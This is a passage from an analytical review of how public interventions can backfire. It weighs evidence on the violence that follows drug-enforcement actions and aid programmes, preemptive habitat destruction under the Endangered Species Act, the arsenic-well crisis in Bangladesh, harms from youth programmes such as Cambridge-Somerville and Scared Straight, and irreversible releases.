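| Seizing drugs | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Military operations | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
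| Federal money for joint anti-drug units | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

(The rows add up to 35 because some studies cover more than one type of action.)

Wadsworth and colleagues report four studies in which selective enforcement, meaning sustained work in a small area or with a particular group, was followed by less violence, three with no change and one with more. These eight results come from seven studies, because they count a 2023 study of a police bicycle patrol in Philadelphia under both "no change" and "more violence". Total crime there did not change significantly, but violent crime and shootings were significantly higher after two years. Since the review is about violence, the study belongs only under "more violence".

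The four favourable studies also cover only two programmes. One was in High Point, North Carolina, where police threatened known dealers with prosecution and residents told them to stop. Violent crime fell by 13 to 18 percent in the targeted areas compared with the rest of the city, though a second analysis found no change in two of four neighbourhoods. The other programme stationed police permanently in Rio de Janeiro's favelas. One study estimated that it prevented 64 deaths but caused 30 others by pushing violence into other favelas, but Wadsworth and colleagues rated that study as low quality. Violence fell under two of the five programmes, did not change under two and rose under one, which is a much weaker record than four favourable studies out of seven.

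These results are mostly associations, and police tend to go where violence is already rising. That could make harmless enforcement look harmful, so it matters how well each study accounts for this.

### How removing a leader can start a fight

Lindo and Padilla-Romo (2015), in *Kingpin Approaches to Fighting Crime and Community Violence*, studied how homicide changed after Mexican authorities captured or killed the leader of a drug-trafficking organisation. They assembled monthly homicide figures for each municipality from 2001 to 2010 and a new record of where each organisation operated. For each organisation, they used only the first removal of a leader in that period. Because these removals happened at different times, they could compare changes in homicide in places where an organisation had just lost its leader with changes elsewhere.

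Homicides rose sharply in the municipality where the leader was captured and stayed high. They also rose, but by less, in other places where the organisation was active, even those far from the capture. They fell in neighbouring municipalities, perhaps because the fighting drew violent people towards the leader's base. The increase at the place of capture therefore overstates the effect on the surrounding region.

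In a Cato Institute brief of the same title, Lindo and Padilla-Romo report several checks on whether the captures caused the rise in homicides. Homicides stayed at their expected level before a capture, which they would not have done if troops moving into the area had started the violence. The additional victims were mainly working-age men, the group most likely to be in the drug trade. Captures did not affect domestic violence or infant mortality, which a general breakdown of order might have raised. This is about as good as evidence gets without an experiment, but it covers only homicide, and leaving leaders free also allows other harms, such as extortion and bribery.

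The usual explanation is a struggle over succession. A leader settles disputes inside the organisation and deters rivals from attacking it. Once he is gone, the profits remain but nobody has an accepted claim to them. Lieutenants fight each other for control, rivals attack, and the organisation may split into smaller groups that fight over territory.

Wadsworth and colleagues warn that researchers mostly proposed such explanations after seeing their results and did not test them. Two comparisons in their review fit the idea, however. In Chicago, violent crime rose for a month after police arrested the leader of the 22 Boys. His successor was disorganised, and rival gangs tried to take the 22 Boys' territory. Violence did not change after police arrested the leader of the Latin Kings, which had a clear structure and replaced him immediately. In Mexico, the 2014 arrest of Joaquín "El Chapo"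 Guzmán did not set off a wave of killings, apparently because a co-founder of his Sinaloa Cartel took over. After his arrest in 2016, Tijuana had about 50 more homicides a month.

The effect also depends on the time window, and the studies disagree about how. Calderón and colleagues found that drug-related homicides were about a third higher in the six months after a leader's removal, with no difference after that. Phillips found 12 percent fewer in the first three months and an increase only later. The cartel has since split, and CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at West Point, describes uneven shifts in violence across Mexican states during the current government's operations. It is still too early for a full assessment.

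Fights over succession explain only some rows of the table. Seizing cocaine makes the rest more expensive, which gives traffickers more to fight over. In one Mexican study, homicides rose most near the American border and where two or more organisations were present. Eradicating coca can lead armed groups to strike back at the government or punish farmers who cooperate. This is closer to what happens when insurgents attack aid projects, because the intervention gives someone a reason to resist. In the one Philippine study, more than half of the drug-related killings took place during police operations, so much of the killing was part of the intervention itself. The table therefore supports the claim that enforcement often goes with violence better than the claim that something worse replaces the target.

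### Less drug crime is a different outcome

*Street-level drug law enforcement*, an Australian Institute of Criminology review by Mazerolle, Eggins and Higginson, found 26 eligible studies, 18 of which reported enough data to calculate an effect. Overall, street-level policing reduced drug crime, especially when police worked with partners, and geographically targeted policing did better than ordinary unfocused policing. The institute's companion review, *The impact of arrest and seizure on drug crime and harms*, found only 13 studies of arresting suppliers and seizing drugs, too few to settle much about their effects on drug crime, use, price, purity or harms.

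The first of these reviews measures drug crime and drug-related calls to the police, while Wadsworth and colleagues measure serious violence. Both can be right, because police can drive dealers off a street corner while shootings continue or increase. Both reviews draw on work in High Point and in Peoria, Illinois, where a similar programme of warnings to offenders made no significant difference to violent crime. A city that adopts street-level policing because it reduces drug crime cannot assume that it will also reduce killings.

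### What the type of action predicts

Differences between countries could explain much of why, in the table, removing leaders looks dangerous and working street by street looks fairly safe. All five Mexican studies of leadership removal found more violence, at least in some places or periods, while the two American ones did not find a lasting increase. One of the American studies was the comparison of the two Chicago gangs, and the other, also in Chicago, found that gang-related shootings were 20 percent lower six months after a leader's arrest. Four of the seven studies of selective enforcement come from the United States and none from Mexico. Mexican organisations are larger, better armed and more able to fight over what a leader leaves behind.

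The better questions are probably whether the action leaves a profitable position open, who could fill it and whether they would have to fight for it. Permanent policing may be safer because officers stay and hold territory that rivals would otherwise fight over. In Rio, residents said that violence returned when the programme ended. In Philadelphia, however, shootings rose while the patrol officers were still on the street. A proper test would compare the same kind of removal in the same country, with and without a ready successor. So far, the only such evidence comes from two gangs in Chicago and two arrests of one man in Mexico.

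## Aid and conservation rules that give others a reason to resist

An intervention gives others a reason to resist when it creates something they want to seize or threatens something they want to keep. When an aid agency brings wheat into a war zone, for example, militias fight over it. In worse replacement, the demand or profit exists before anyone intervenes, as when Mexican troops remove a cartel leader and his rivals fight over the existing drug trade. The feature is reason to resist if whatever people would have fought over or feared would not exist had the planners cancelled the programme before announcing it.

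Resistance alone does not amount to a backfire, since the harm it causes may be smaller than the intervention's benefit.

### Two anti-poverty programmes in the Philippines

The most useful comparison is between two large anti-poverty programmes that the same Philippine government department ran in the same decade. Violence rose under one and fell under the other. Several insurgencies were active at the time, and the largest armed group, the communist New People's Army, had about 7,000 fighters.

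The older programme, KALAHI-CIDSS, began in 2003 with $180 million from the World Bank. Villagers met to propose small public works, and elected delegates from each village then decided which ones to fund. A typical municipality received about $150,000 a round, or 15 percent of its annual budget, for three or four rounds. Only the poorest quarter of municipalities in each participating province qualified. In a province with 40 municipalities, the tenth poorest therefore got an offer and the eleventh did not, although the two were almost equally poor. Crost, Felter and Johnston (2012), in *Aid Under Fire*, compared 399 municipalities within six places of this line. If nothing else changes abruptly at the line, a jump in violence there is an effect of the programme. (Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design.)

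Municipalities just inside the eligibility line had about twice as many casualties as would otherwise be expected. In the year before the programme reached them, there had been almost no difference. If the effect was the same in all 184 participating municipalities, the programme caused between 470 and 720 extra casualties in three years. That total is uncertain. Among eligible municipalities, casualties fell with distance from the line, so the effect may have been smaller in the poorest ones.

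The newer programme, Pantawid Pamilya, pays poor families who send their children to school and have them vaccinated. The World Bank started a randomised trial of it in 2009, with 65 villages that received payments straight away and 65 that waited until 2011. *Conditional Cash Transfers, Civil Conflict and Insurgent Influence* (Crost, Felter and Johnston, 2014) uses the trial to measure how the payments affected violence. Both studies rely on the Philippine military's own incident reports.

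| | KALAHI-CIDSS | Pantawid Pamilya |
|---|---|---|
| Form of aid | Grants for small public works | $200 to $370 a year for each family |
| How it arrived | Public meetings, then construction | Mostly electronic transfers to bank accounts |
| Effect on violence | 0.85 to 1.32 more casualties per municipality a year | 0.10 to 0.12 fewer incidents per village a year |
| Usual level of violence | 0.94 casualties per municipality a year | About 0.1 incidents per village a year before the trial |
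| When the effect was largest | The six months before the scheduled start | The first year |

The cash result rests on few events. An annual drop of 0.10 to 0.12 incidents per village is only seven or eight incidents a year across 65 villages, and the difference looked smaller in the second year. The 2016 version of *Conditional Cash Transfers, Civil Conflict, and Insurgent Influence* reports a substantial decrease only for the first nine months. Still, because the villages were chosen by lottery, their selection is unlikely to explain the difference, and there was no sign that violence had moved to nearby villages.

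A village can also be peaceful because insurgents have taken it over, perhaps helped by taxing the new cash, and nobody is left to fight them. Crost and colleagues checked for this with the military's ratings of insurgent influence, which fell in the villages that received payments. But the military reported some insurgent influence in only 40 of the 260 village-years, so this check also depends on small numbers.

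Arcand and colleagues also challenge the KALAHI-CIDSS result. They used newspaper reports and found that the programme reduced casualties in at least one of the country's conflicts. Crost and colleagues reply that the newspaper data contain far fewer incidents and probably miss many. Even if Crost and colleagues' estimate is right, it doesn't establish net harm, because it leaves out any gains in health and income from the public works.

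### Why insurgents attacked one programme and not the other

Insurgents might attack an aid project to take its money or to stop it from succeeding. In KALAHI-CIDSS, the evidence points more towards sabotage. Roughly half to two thirds of the extra casualties occurred during the six months of preparation, when officials were explaining the programme to residents and had not yet paid out any money. Insurgents started most of the extra violence, and government forces suffered most of the casualties. Violence involving political insurgents rose, but violence involving criminal gangs, who would have wanted the money just as much, did not.

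Extortion remains a possible motive, since insurgents may have attacked early to show municipal officials what would happen if they did not pay. The gangs may also have wanted to attack but lacked the strength. In the final version of *Aid Under Fire*, Crost, Johnston and Felter (2014) proposed that insurgents were sabotaging the programme because its success would weaken support for them. Sabotage sometimes worked, as some municipalities declined to take part and the department dropped others because it feared for its staff.

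Another study of the same trial found that the cash payments increased support for politicians in office, so if insurgents attack programmes that make the government popular, they should have attacked the payments too. Crost and colleagues suggest that the payments were hard to attack. A public meeting has a set time and place, and a half-built road can't be moved, whereas a bank transfer to a mother is almost invisible. The payments may also have made recruitment harder. One official recalled that wives on the island of Basilan pressed their husbands to hand in their guns, in case the family lost its payments for having a weapon in the house.

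On this account, both programmes gave insurgents a reason to resist, but only one gave them an easy way to do it. This makes a reason to resist less reliable as a predictor, because an observer who looked only for motive would have expected trouble from both. It is better to ask who loses if the programme succeeds and whether they can reach it in time to stop it.

Comparing the two studies can't prove that visibility made the difference, because the programmes also differed in what they gave people and how long they took to arrive. One study also counts casualties per municipality, while the other counts incidents per village. Cash isn't inherently safe either. Premand and Rohner point out in *Cash and Conflict* that armed groups can loot cash or the goods people buy with it, and that an expanding government programme may attract attacks meant to undermine the state.

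The idea that insurgents need time and a target fits evidence from Iraq, where small projects that the American army ran alongside patrols were followed by less violence. Crost and colleagues suggest that insurgents had little chance to anticipate these projects. But a village grant programme in Afghanistan that was much like KALAHI-CIDSS had no detectable effect on insurgent violence, so public meetings and construction do not always lead to attacks.

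### Food aid and the American harvest

Food aid is easier to steal than money sent by bank transfer. *US Food Aid and Civil Conflict* (Nunn and Qian, 2014) collects accounts of armed groups profiting from food aid. In Somalia in the early 1990s, between 20 and 80 percent of food shipments were looted or confiscated, and the looters traded the food for weapons in Ethiopia. During the Biafran war in Nigeria, the rebel leader let aid in only on his own planes, charged the agencies for the space and filled the rest of the hold with arms. After the Rwandan genocide, extremists in refugee camps near Goma taxed the refugees' rations and rebuilt their militia.

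These cases show that food aid can sustain a war, but they don't show its average effect. Comparing countries that receive a lot of food aid with those that receive little doesn't show it either, because donors send food to places that are already at war. Nunn and Qian needed something that changed the amount of aid but had no other connection with the wars, so they used the American wheat harvest. The government bought surplus wheat from farmers at a set price and shipped much of it abroad the following year, so good weather in Kansas meant more food aid.

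Nunn and Qian studied 125 countries from 1971 to 2006 and estimated that, for an average recipient, 10 percent more American food aid raised the chance of conflict in a given year by 0.7 percentage points, from a base of 17.6 percent. The extra aid mainly prolonged small civil wars and had little effect on whether new ones began. To estimate the effect of aid, they compared how conflict changed with the size of American harvests in countries that regularly received the food and countries that rarely did. In an invented example, regular recipients are in conflict 20 percent of the time after small harvests and 25 percent after large ones, while the other countries go from 14 to 15 percent. Nunn and Qian would attribute the 4-point difference between those increases to food aid.

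This effect is large. If it is linear, ending American food aid would lower an average recipient's risk of conflict from 17.6 to about 10.7 percent.

Christian and Barrett (2022), in *Spurious Regressions and Panel IV Estimation*, argue that the result may be a coincidence. American wheat production rose slowly for years and then fell, and so did the amount of conflict in the developing world. Comparing high-wheat years with low-wheat years is therefore close to comparing the middle of the period with its two ends. The 36 harvests thus provide only one or two independent comparisons, and two trends that rise and fall this slowly will often line up by chance.

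To make the point, they chose worldwide sales of audio cassettes, which also rose and fell over those years but could not cause wars. In a simplified version of the analysis, which left out the comparison between regular and rare recipients, they used cassette sales in place of the wheat harvest and got a more precise estimate.

The comparison between regular and rare recipients is meant to remove this kind of trend, but it works only if the trend is the same in both groups. Conflict rose and fell strongly among regular recipients and not among rare ones, so most of the trend remains after the subtraction.

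Christian and Barrett then replaced the harvest with 1,000 series of random numbers, each drifting up or down from year to year. A sound method should find that food aid "reduces" conflict in about half of these trials, but this one did so in only 23.8 percent, even with the comparison between groups. The reason lies in how the estimate works:

estimated effect of aid = (change in conflict when the series rises) ÷ (change in aid when the series rises)

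Aid and conflict rose and fell together. A random series that happens to move with or against them gives the numerator and denominator of the fraction the same sign, so the result tends to be positive.

A standard remedy is to compare changes from one year to the next, which removes slow waves. When Christian and Barrett did this with the real harvests, in the simplified version, the estimate turned negative and was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Nunn and Qian's method depends on food arriving the year after a harvest, so yearly changes should show some trace of the effect. Its absence seriously weakens their estimate but doesn't prove that food aid is harmless, since yearly changes are noisy and a war that food aid prolongs may show the effect only slowly. Christian and Barrett also say that the cassettes do not rule out a real effect. Christian and Barrett (2024) have since published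 the critique in *The Economic Journal*. The theft of food aid is still well documented, but the average effect of food aid on civil war is unknown.

### How much evidence there is on aid and violence

The two Philippine studies are unusually good for this field. Christian and Barrett cite a 2017 systematic review in which Christoph Zürcher identified 9,413 relevant studies of development aid and violence. Only 19 had a plausible way of separating cause from coincidence. Most of the 19 compared places within a single country, and five followed several countries over time.

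Studies of aid as a whole also disagree. Of those that Nunn and Qian discuss, one found that total development aid had no effect on conflict, and another found that it reduced conflict. Others linked World Bank projects in the Philippines and American military aid in Colombia to more conflict. Some of the disagreement probably comes from grouping very different kinds of aid together. A budget grant to a finance ministry, a truck of wheat and a village meeting give armed groups different things to seize or attack, so aid may have no single effect on conflict.

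### Cutting down trees before the woodpeckers arrive

People can also resist an intervention legally and without violence. The American Endangered Species Act of 1973 makes it illegal to harm a listed animal, and regulators and courts have interpreted harm to include damage to its habitat. The Act doesn't restrict how owners use suitable habitat where no listed animals live, but if one moves in, they can lose the use of the land without compensation. This gives them a reason to keep listed animals off their land.

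The red-cockaded woodpecker lives in the pine forests of the American South, usually nests in trees more than 70 years old, and may travel up to 15 miles to find a new home. Guidelines from 1985 required private owners to protect between 60 and 300 acres for each colony. *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2003) reports that keeping 200 acres of mature pine for one colony cost an owner between $30,000 and $200,000 in lost timber.

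Even a small chance of such a loss can lead an owner to cut sooner. Suppose a stand of pines gains 5 percent in value each year and the owner could earn 4 percent by selling the timber and investing the money, so waiting is worthwhile. If there is also a 2 percent chance each year that woodpeckers will settle there and put the trees off limits, the trees would have to gain about 6 percent a year (4 + 2) to justify waiting, and the owner does better to cut now. (This leaves out the value of the next crop of trees.) The risk also grows as the trees age, because the birds prefer old ones.

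Lueck and Michael tested this with data from 1984 to 1990 on more than 1,000 forest plots in North Carolina. Owners were more likely to harvest plots close to woodpecker colonies, and they cut the trees there younger. No other endangered species in the area confounded the comparison. Plots near colonies may still have differed from the rest in ways that affect logging, but the practice was openly discussed. In a guide for developers, the National Association of Home Builders said the surest way to avoid trouble was to keep land in a condition that no protected species could occupy, which it called the "scorched earth" technique.

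The same law had the opposite effect on public land. Lueck and Michael (2004), in *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act*, found that the restrictions reduced logging in the Pacific Northwest's national forests, where the northern spotted owl lives. Public forest managers don't own the timber, and the companies that buy it can't decide to cut early. As in the Philippines, the people who stood to lose caused damage only where they could act first. This comparison is weaker than the Philippine one because the regions and birds differ.

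This evidence doesn't show that the law left the woodpecker worse off. Colonies in the North Carolina Sandhills declined by more than a third between the early 1980s and 1990, but hardwoods were also crowding out the pines, and isolated groups of birds were dying out. The law protected trees around existing colonies but encouraged owners to destroy places where new ones could form. Whether the losses exceeded the gains depends on how much owners would have cut around existing colonies without the law, which nobody has observed.

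### Safe harbour agreements

In 1995 the US Fish and Wildlife Service introduced agreements meant to remove the motive for early cutting. Surveyors count the woodpeckers on a property when the owner joins, and the owner promises to maintain at least that number. If more birds arrive, the owner may later remove their trees, though News From The States reports that he must give 60 days' notice so officials can try to move the birds first. An owner who joins with no woodpeckers can therefore let his pines grow old without losing the right to cut them.

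Early cutting did become less common. Lueck and Michael found clear signs of it in data from the 1980s and little evidence of it in the 1990s. But safe harbour agreements can explain at most part of the decline. In 1992, three years before the agreements began, the Fish and Wildlife Service drafted new guidelines that roughly halved the acreage of old pine an owner had to keep for each colony, which also lowered the cost of having woodpeckers on the land. A fair test of the agreements would compare similar owners who could and could not join, under the same acreage rules.

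The agreements did not end the practice either. In 2006 the Service told residents of Boiling Spring Lakes, a small city in North Carolina, that it had detected woodpeckers nearby and was mapping their habitat. According to Reason's *Woodpecker Massacre* (2006), owners feared strict limits on building and began felling mature pines. Within months the city issued 368 permits for cutting timber, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *More on ESA-Induced Habitat Loss* attributes largely to fear of federal regulation. As in the preparation phase of KALAHI-CIDSS, officials had announced possible action long before they could protect anything. Safe harbour was probably less attractive there than in a commercial forest, because someone who wants to build a house on a small plot gains little from permission to cut the trees later.

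The agreements could also become pointless if the government stopped counting habitat destruction as harm, according to a warning quoted in News From The States. Owners would no longer need permission to cut down the trees, so they would have no reason to promise to keep any woodpeckers.

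## Programmes that harm in ways their evaluators do not measure

Some harms can grow for years while a programme's own figures improve, unlike casualties from attacks on an aid project, which somebody counts. Unmeasured harm is present when a programme could plausibly cause serious harm that nobody is tracking. For example, a water programme that counts only cases of diarrhoea will not detect a poison that causes cancer twenty years later.

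The word "plausible" excludes harms that nobody could have imagined. Suppose the paint on a village pump makes children ill. If it contains lead, which doctors already know is poisonous, someone could have named the danger and tested for it. If it contains a new compound that nobody has linked to illness, no reasonable list of outcomes would have included the harm. Which harms count as plausible changes as knowledge grows, so whether a programme has this feature depends on the date.

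### Arsenic in Bangladesh's wells

Many people in rural Bangladesh used to drink surface water containing germs that cause cholera and dysentery. From the 1970s, the government, UNICEF and other organisations paid for shallow tube wells, narrow pipes that bring up groundwater, often in a family's own yard. According to *When Water Quality Crises Drive Change*, a comparison of several contamination disasters, about 2.5 million rural wells supplied 95 percent of the population with "safe" water by the early 1990s. Water counted as safe if it was low in germs, regardless of how much arsenic it contained.

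Himalayan sediments naturally release arsenic into the region's groundwater. *Throwing the Baby out with the Drinking Water* (Buchmann, Field and colleagues, 2019) and *Nutritional Status among the Children of Age Group 5-14 Years* both report that this took years to discover.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1983 | Doctors in West Bengal, the neighbouring Indian state, diagnose arsenic poisoning from groundwater |
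| 1987 | Geologists find traces of arsenic in Bangladesh |
| 1993 | Government engineers confirm contamination in four wells in one Bangladeshi village |
| 1994 | Doctors identify eight patients in the same area |
| 1997 | The World Health Organization (WHO) declares a major public health issue |
| 1998 | The British Geological Survey measures arsenic in wells across the country |
| 1999 | The government begins testing about 5 million wells |

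*Access to Drinking-water and Arsenicosis in Bangladesh* (Caldwell, Smith and colleagues, 2006) reports that an estimated 27 percent of shallow wells exceeded Bangladesh's arsenic limit of 50 micrograms per litre. About 35 million people were drinking water above that limit, and 57 million above the WHO's stricter limit of 10 micrograms. By 2012–13 these two groups had shrunk only to 20 million and 40 million, according to *Groundwater arsenic and education attainment in Bangladesh*.

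Arsenic was a plausible danger in Bangladesh by 1983, because poisoning was known in West Bengal, which has similar geology. Nobody seems to have anticipated it in Bangladesh until the WHO raised the possibility ten years later. The planners are harder to fault for wells from the 1970s, before the poisoning in West Bengal was known.

A small survey would have been enough to find the problem. If 27 percent of wells exceed the limit, the chance that 20 wells picked at random all pass is 0.73²⁰, or about 1 in 540. (Contamination is worse in the south, so the 20 wells would have to come from all over the country.)

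### Did the wells do net harm?

In *Identifying the hidden costs of a public health success*, Rosenzweig (2014) calls the result "the largest poisoning of a population in the history of the world". He also reports that the wells substantially reduced illness from diarrhoea and that people became taller and heavier. Deaths from diarrhoea fell too, but *Impact of tubewell access and tubewell depth on childhood diarrhea* cautions that other health programmes were running in the same decades, so how much of the decline the wells caused is unclear.

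Estimates of the damage from arsenic differ widely. Argos and colleagues followed more than 10,000 adults in the district of Araihazar and attributed about 20 percent of all deaths to arsenic. Buchmann and colleagues object that villages with clean wells there had 42 percent more assets, so poverty probably explains some of those deaths. Lokuge and colleagues counted only diseases with strong evidence that arsenic causes them, and attributed 0.3 percent of the national burden of disease to arsenic, compared with 7.2 to 12.1 percent for diarrhoeal disease.

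Lokuge and colleagues also estimated that giving up a shallow well raises a household's risk of diarrhoeal disease by 20 percent. If every household gave up its shallow well, the extra disease would equal 1.4 to 2.4 percent of the national burden, five to eight times their figure for arsenic. The arsenic figure is probably too low, since arsenic can take decades to cause cancer, and it leaves out other losses, such as schooling. In places with unsafe wells, young men had about half a year less schooling if they reported no arsenic-free source.

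These estimates are loose, but they favour the wells.

Even so, most of the damage was avoidable. Only about 1 percent of deep wells exceeded the national limit for arsenic, though they cost around $800 each, compared with $200 for a shallow well. A programme that tested for arsenic and drilled more deep wells would have done better.

### The campaign to abandon the wells

Testers painted 1.4 million contaminated wells red and 3.5 million others green, and officials urged families to stop drinking from the red ones. By 2004 an estimated 80 percent of the population knew about the danger, and 70 percent said they had switched water sources to avoid it. The campaign succeeded by those measures, but some families went back to surface water, and others had to carry water home from a distant well and store it.

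Buchmann and colleagues studied what happened to children in Barisal, a heavily contaminated district. They surveyed households in 2007, tested the nearest shallow well in 2009, and compared 12,277 births in 2,862 households. Arsenic varies so much over short distances that 88 percent of contaminated wells are within 100 metres of a clean one. Which neighbour had the bad well was therefore largely a matter of luck. Within each village, they calculated:

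effect of the campaign = (change in child deaths near contaminated wells) − (change in child deaths near clean wells)

Death rates in the two groups were almost identical before the campaign and diverged right after it. Among children born after the campaign, those near contaminated wells were 5.2 percentage points more likely to die before the age of five (standard margin of error 1.4 to 8.9 points), a 46 percent increase on the usual rate of about 11 percent. The estimated increase in deaths in the first year of life was 1.9 points, which is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

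The proposed explanation is that stored water picks up germs from hands and cups, and that people who have to fetch water drink less of it, which is dangerous for a child with diarrhoea. In Araihazar, families who switched to a safe well spent fifteen times as long collecting water. If this explanation is right, a deep well close to home should protect children. The increase in deaths was smaller where there were more deep wells within 400 metres, but for deaths before age five, that difference is not statistically significant once the analysis controls for family characteristics.

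The size of the effect is also hard to believe. Diarrhoea caused about a quarter of deaths under five, so it would have had to kill nearly three times as many children to account for a 46 percent increase. Lokuge and colleagues had predicted only 20 percent more diarrhoeal disease, which would raise child deaths by about 5 percent. The campaign probably caused some child deaths in Barisal, but perhaps far fewer than the headline estimate implies.

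A column on the economics site Ideas for India reports that the same campaign led mothers in contaminated areas to breastfeed for longer, and that infant health improved. This benefit and the harm could both be real if breast milk protected babies and the danger came after weaning.

Buchmann and colleagues conclude that arsenic had little effect on how long adults lived, which would mean the campaign clearly backfired. Their evidence for this is weaker. Adults near contaminated wells had a 27 percent higher risk of dying after 2000 and no higher risk before, which they attribute to the change of water source. But people who began drinking arsenic in the 1970s or 1980s might also start dying of it after 2000. If so, the campaign could still prevent many deaths in later decades, and its net effect is still uncertain.

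The danger to children was much easier to foresee than the arsenic had been, because the wells were drilled to protect them from diarrhoea. Lokuge and colleagues published their warning in 2003, but the 2004 national arsenic policy still favoured surface water over groundwater, partly because of an unfounded fear that the deep wells were contaminated too.

### The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

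Arsenic leaves a chemical trace, but harm from a counselling programme may be detectable only by comparing people who took part with people who did not. Richard Cabot, a Harvard physician, planned for such a comparison when he founded the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study in Massachusetts in 1935. Psychologists matched 650 boys in pairs on 142 characteristics, and a coin toss decided which boy in each pair would get help. Counsellors visited the treated boys about twice a month for an average of five and a half years, tutored them, took them on trips and advised their families. The other boys got no help from the study. Wartime shortages cut the study to 253 pairs in 1942.

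Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2022), in *Cohort Profile*, describe four follow-ups.

| Follow-up | Ages | Outcomes tracked | Treated group compared with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 14–22 | Court records | No significant difference (96 boys in court against 92) |
| 1956 | 22–30 | Convictions, alcoholism | No significant difference (107 convicted of a serious crime against 95) |
| 1975–79 | 45–53 | Convictions, alcoholism, health, work, death | Significantly worse on seven measures |
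| 2016–18 | 84–92 | Death | No significant difference (220 dead against 210, in 235 pairs) |

The third follow-up, by Joan McCord, made the study famous. Treated men were more likely to show signs of alcoholism and mental illness, to have stress-related disorders such as high blood pressure, and to have died before 35. They had less prestigious jobs and liked them less. Among men with at least one conviction, the treated men were more likely to have several. Yet about two thirds of the treated men McCord traced said the programme had helped them, according to NZ Skeptics' *Is Counselling Useful?* (1995), and most remembered their counsellors fondly. The men could not know how their lives would have gone without a counsellor.

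The evidence of harm is weaker than its reputation suggests. The finding about repeat offenders leaves out everyone with a clean record, so it does not compare the two groups that the coin tosses created. McCord's first analysis also did not use the matched pairs, though her 1981 analysis did. A later check found that the control boys had started with small advantages on 19 of 20 characteristics.

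Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2019), in *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality*, found no significant difference in deaths before 40 (18 treated men against 14 controls) or at any later cut-off up to 65. They conclude that the earlier harm did not persist. But an early death cannot be reversed, so if the difference faded, either the control group caught up or the original gap was partly luck. Over the whole of life, they estimated that treated men had an 18 percent higher risk of death at any given age, with a margin of error from 2 percent lower to 41 percent higher. The programme did not help on any measure in the table, and it may have done harm.

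### The dispute over peer influence

McCord came to blame the boys' influence on one another. Young people reward each other's bad behaviour with laughter or respect and so learn more of it, a process researchers call deviancy training. She found that much of the harm was among treated boys who had gone to summer camps, where they spent a lot of unstructured time together. But counsellors chose which boys to send and may have picked those already at most risk.

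A randomised trial of the Adolescent Transitions Program offers better evidence. *Substance Use Outcomes from Two Formats of a Cognitive-Behavioral Intervention* reports that teenagers in groups that taught self-control got on better with their families but smoked more and behaved worse at school, one and three years later. An evaluator who looked only at family life would have reported a success. Problems grew most where group members encouraged one another's misbehaviour during unstructured breaks.

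Weiss, Caron and colleagues, in *Iatrogenic Effects of Group Treatment for Antisocial Youth*, doubt that this mechanism matters much. They argue that a teenager who spends every afternoon with delinquent friends gains little further bad influence from an hour a week in a treatment group. They also point out that the reported effects are often small or only marginally significant, and that unstructured socialising is often not part of the treatment. This last objection matters to a therapist asking whether the treatment itself is at fault, but less to a town deciding whether to run a camp, because the boys would not be sharing a cabin without the camp. The argument about outside friends is stronger, but it does not cover a boy with few delinquent friends whom a programme places among serious offenders, the mixture that worried McCord.

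Most group programmes do not seem to do harm. Handwerk and colleagues (2000), in *The Iatrogenic Effects of Group Intervention for Antisocial Youth*, found harm in only a few of the studies they reviewed and large improvements under well-developed programmes. Putting troubled teenagers together is therefore a poor predictor of harm by itself. A lack of structure may be a better predictor. Welsh and Rocque cite a study of nearly 400 activities in an after-school programme, which found that children were more likely to applaud bad behaviour when the activity was loosely organised.

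### Scared Straight and the missing comparison

Evaluators can also miss harm to the outcome that a programme targets. Suppose 30 of 100 boys get into trouble in the year before a prison visit and 20 in the year after, so the visit appears to work. But if the number fell from 30 to 15 among 100 similar boys who stayed at home, because many boys calm down as they grow older, the visit led five more boys into trouble.

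Welsh and Rocque counted seven controlled results for Scared Straight's prison visits, of which two were significantly harmful. If the visits had no effect, two or more harmful results would turn up by chance only about 1 percent of the time. The evidence is a little weaker than that figure suggests, because Welsh and Rocque reviewed 15 kinds of programme and some programme was likely to look unusually bad. Peer influence could explain the harm, as could labelling, in which young people come to behave like criminals because adults treat them as criminals, but the counts don't show which.

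### What an observer could have checked

Observers can tell before any harm appears whether a programme's evaluators track only a few outcomes, rely on participants' approval or lack a comparison group. These weaknesses are very common even in programmes that do no harm, so they are of little help in predicting whether a particular programme will backfire. They do, however, make a favourable evaluation weak evidence of safety.

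A more useful check is to ask what the old arrangement protected people from and what the new one exposes them to. Planners who asked this about the wells would have had to consider what groundwater contains that pond water does not. Asking the same question identifies diarrhoea as a risk of the arsenic campaign and contact with the other boys as a risk of a summer camp.

Simply measuring more outcomes produces false alarms. An evaluator who tests 40 outcomes of a programme that has no effect should expect about one to look significantly harmful by chance. It is better to name the few most plausible harms in advance and decide how bad they would have to be to stop the programme. Medical researchers already work this way when they test a drug for safety as well as efficacy. McCord argued that choosing a social programme would remain "a dangerous guess" without the same practice.

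## Releases and withdrawals that cannot be undone

Deciding in advance when to stop a programme helps only if stopping it ends the harm. A family in Bangladesh can go back to its old well, but nobody can retrieve an insect population that has bred in the wild for ten years, so releasing the insect is irreversible. The best-known irreversible steps often also have effects that spread without further help, or happen everywhere at once. Irreversibility, unaided spread and simultaneous action can each occur without the other two.

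| Action | Can people reverse it? | Does it spread by itself? | Does it happen everywhere at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felling an old pine forest | Not for decades | No | No |
| Releasing a tropical insect that dies in the first frost | Yes, by waiting | Yes, until winter | No |
| Moving a country's clocks forward | Yes | No | Yes |
| Releasing cane toads in Queensland | No | Yes | No |
| Withdrawing one type of polio vaccine in 2016 | Only with difficulty | Yes | Yes |

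When a harmful intervention spreads, it also harms places where nobody chose to introduce it. When people introduce an intervention everywhere at once, they leave no place that could serve as a warning or a comparison.

### Why permanence does not settle the sign

Suppose an insect released to control a weed has a 90 percent chance of doing good worth 10 a year and a 10 percent chance of doing damage worth 100 a year. If people can remove a harmful insect after two years, the expected value over 50 years is 0.9 × 10 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 × 2 = +430. If they cannot remove it, the damage lasts all 50 years and the expected value falls to 450 − 500 = −50, even though the chance of harm is the same. If the damage were only 30 a year, even a permanent release would have an expected value of 450 − 150 = +300.

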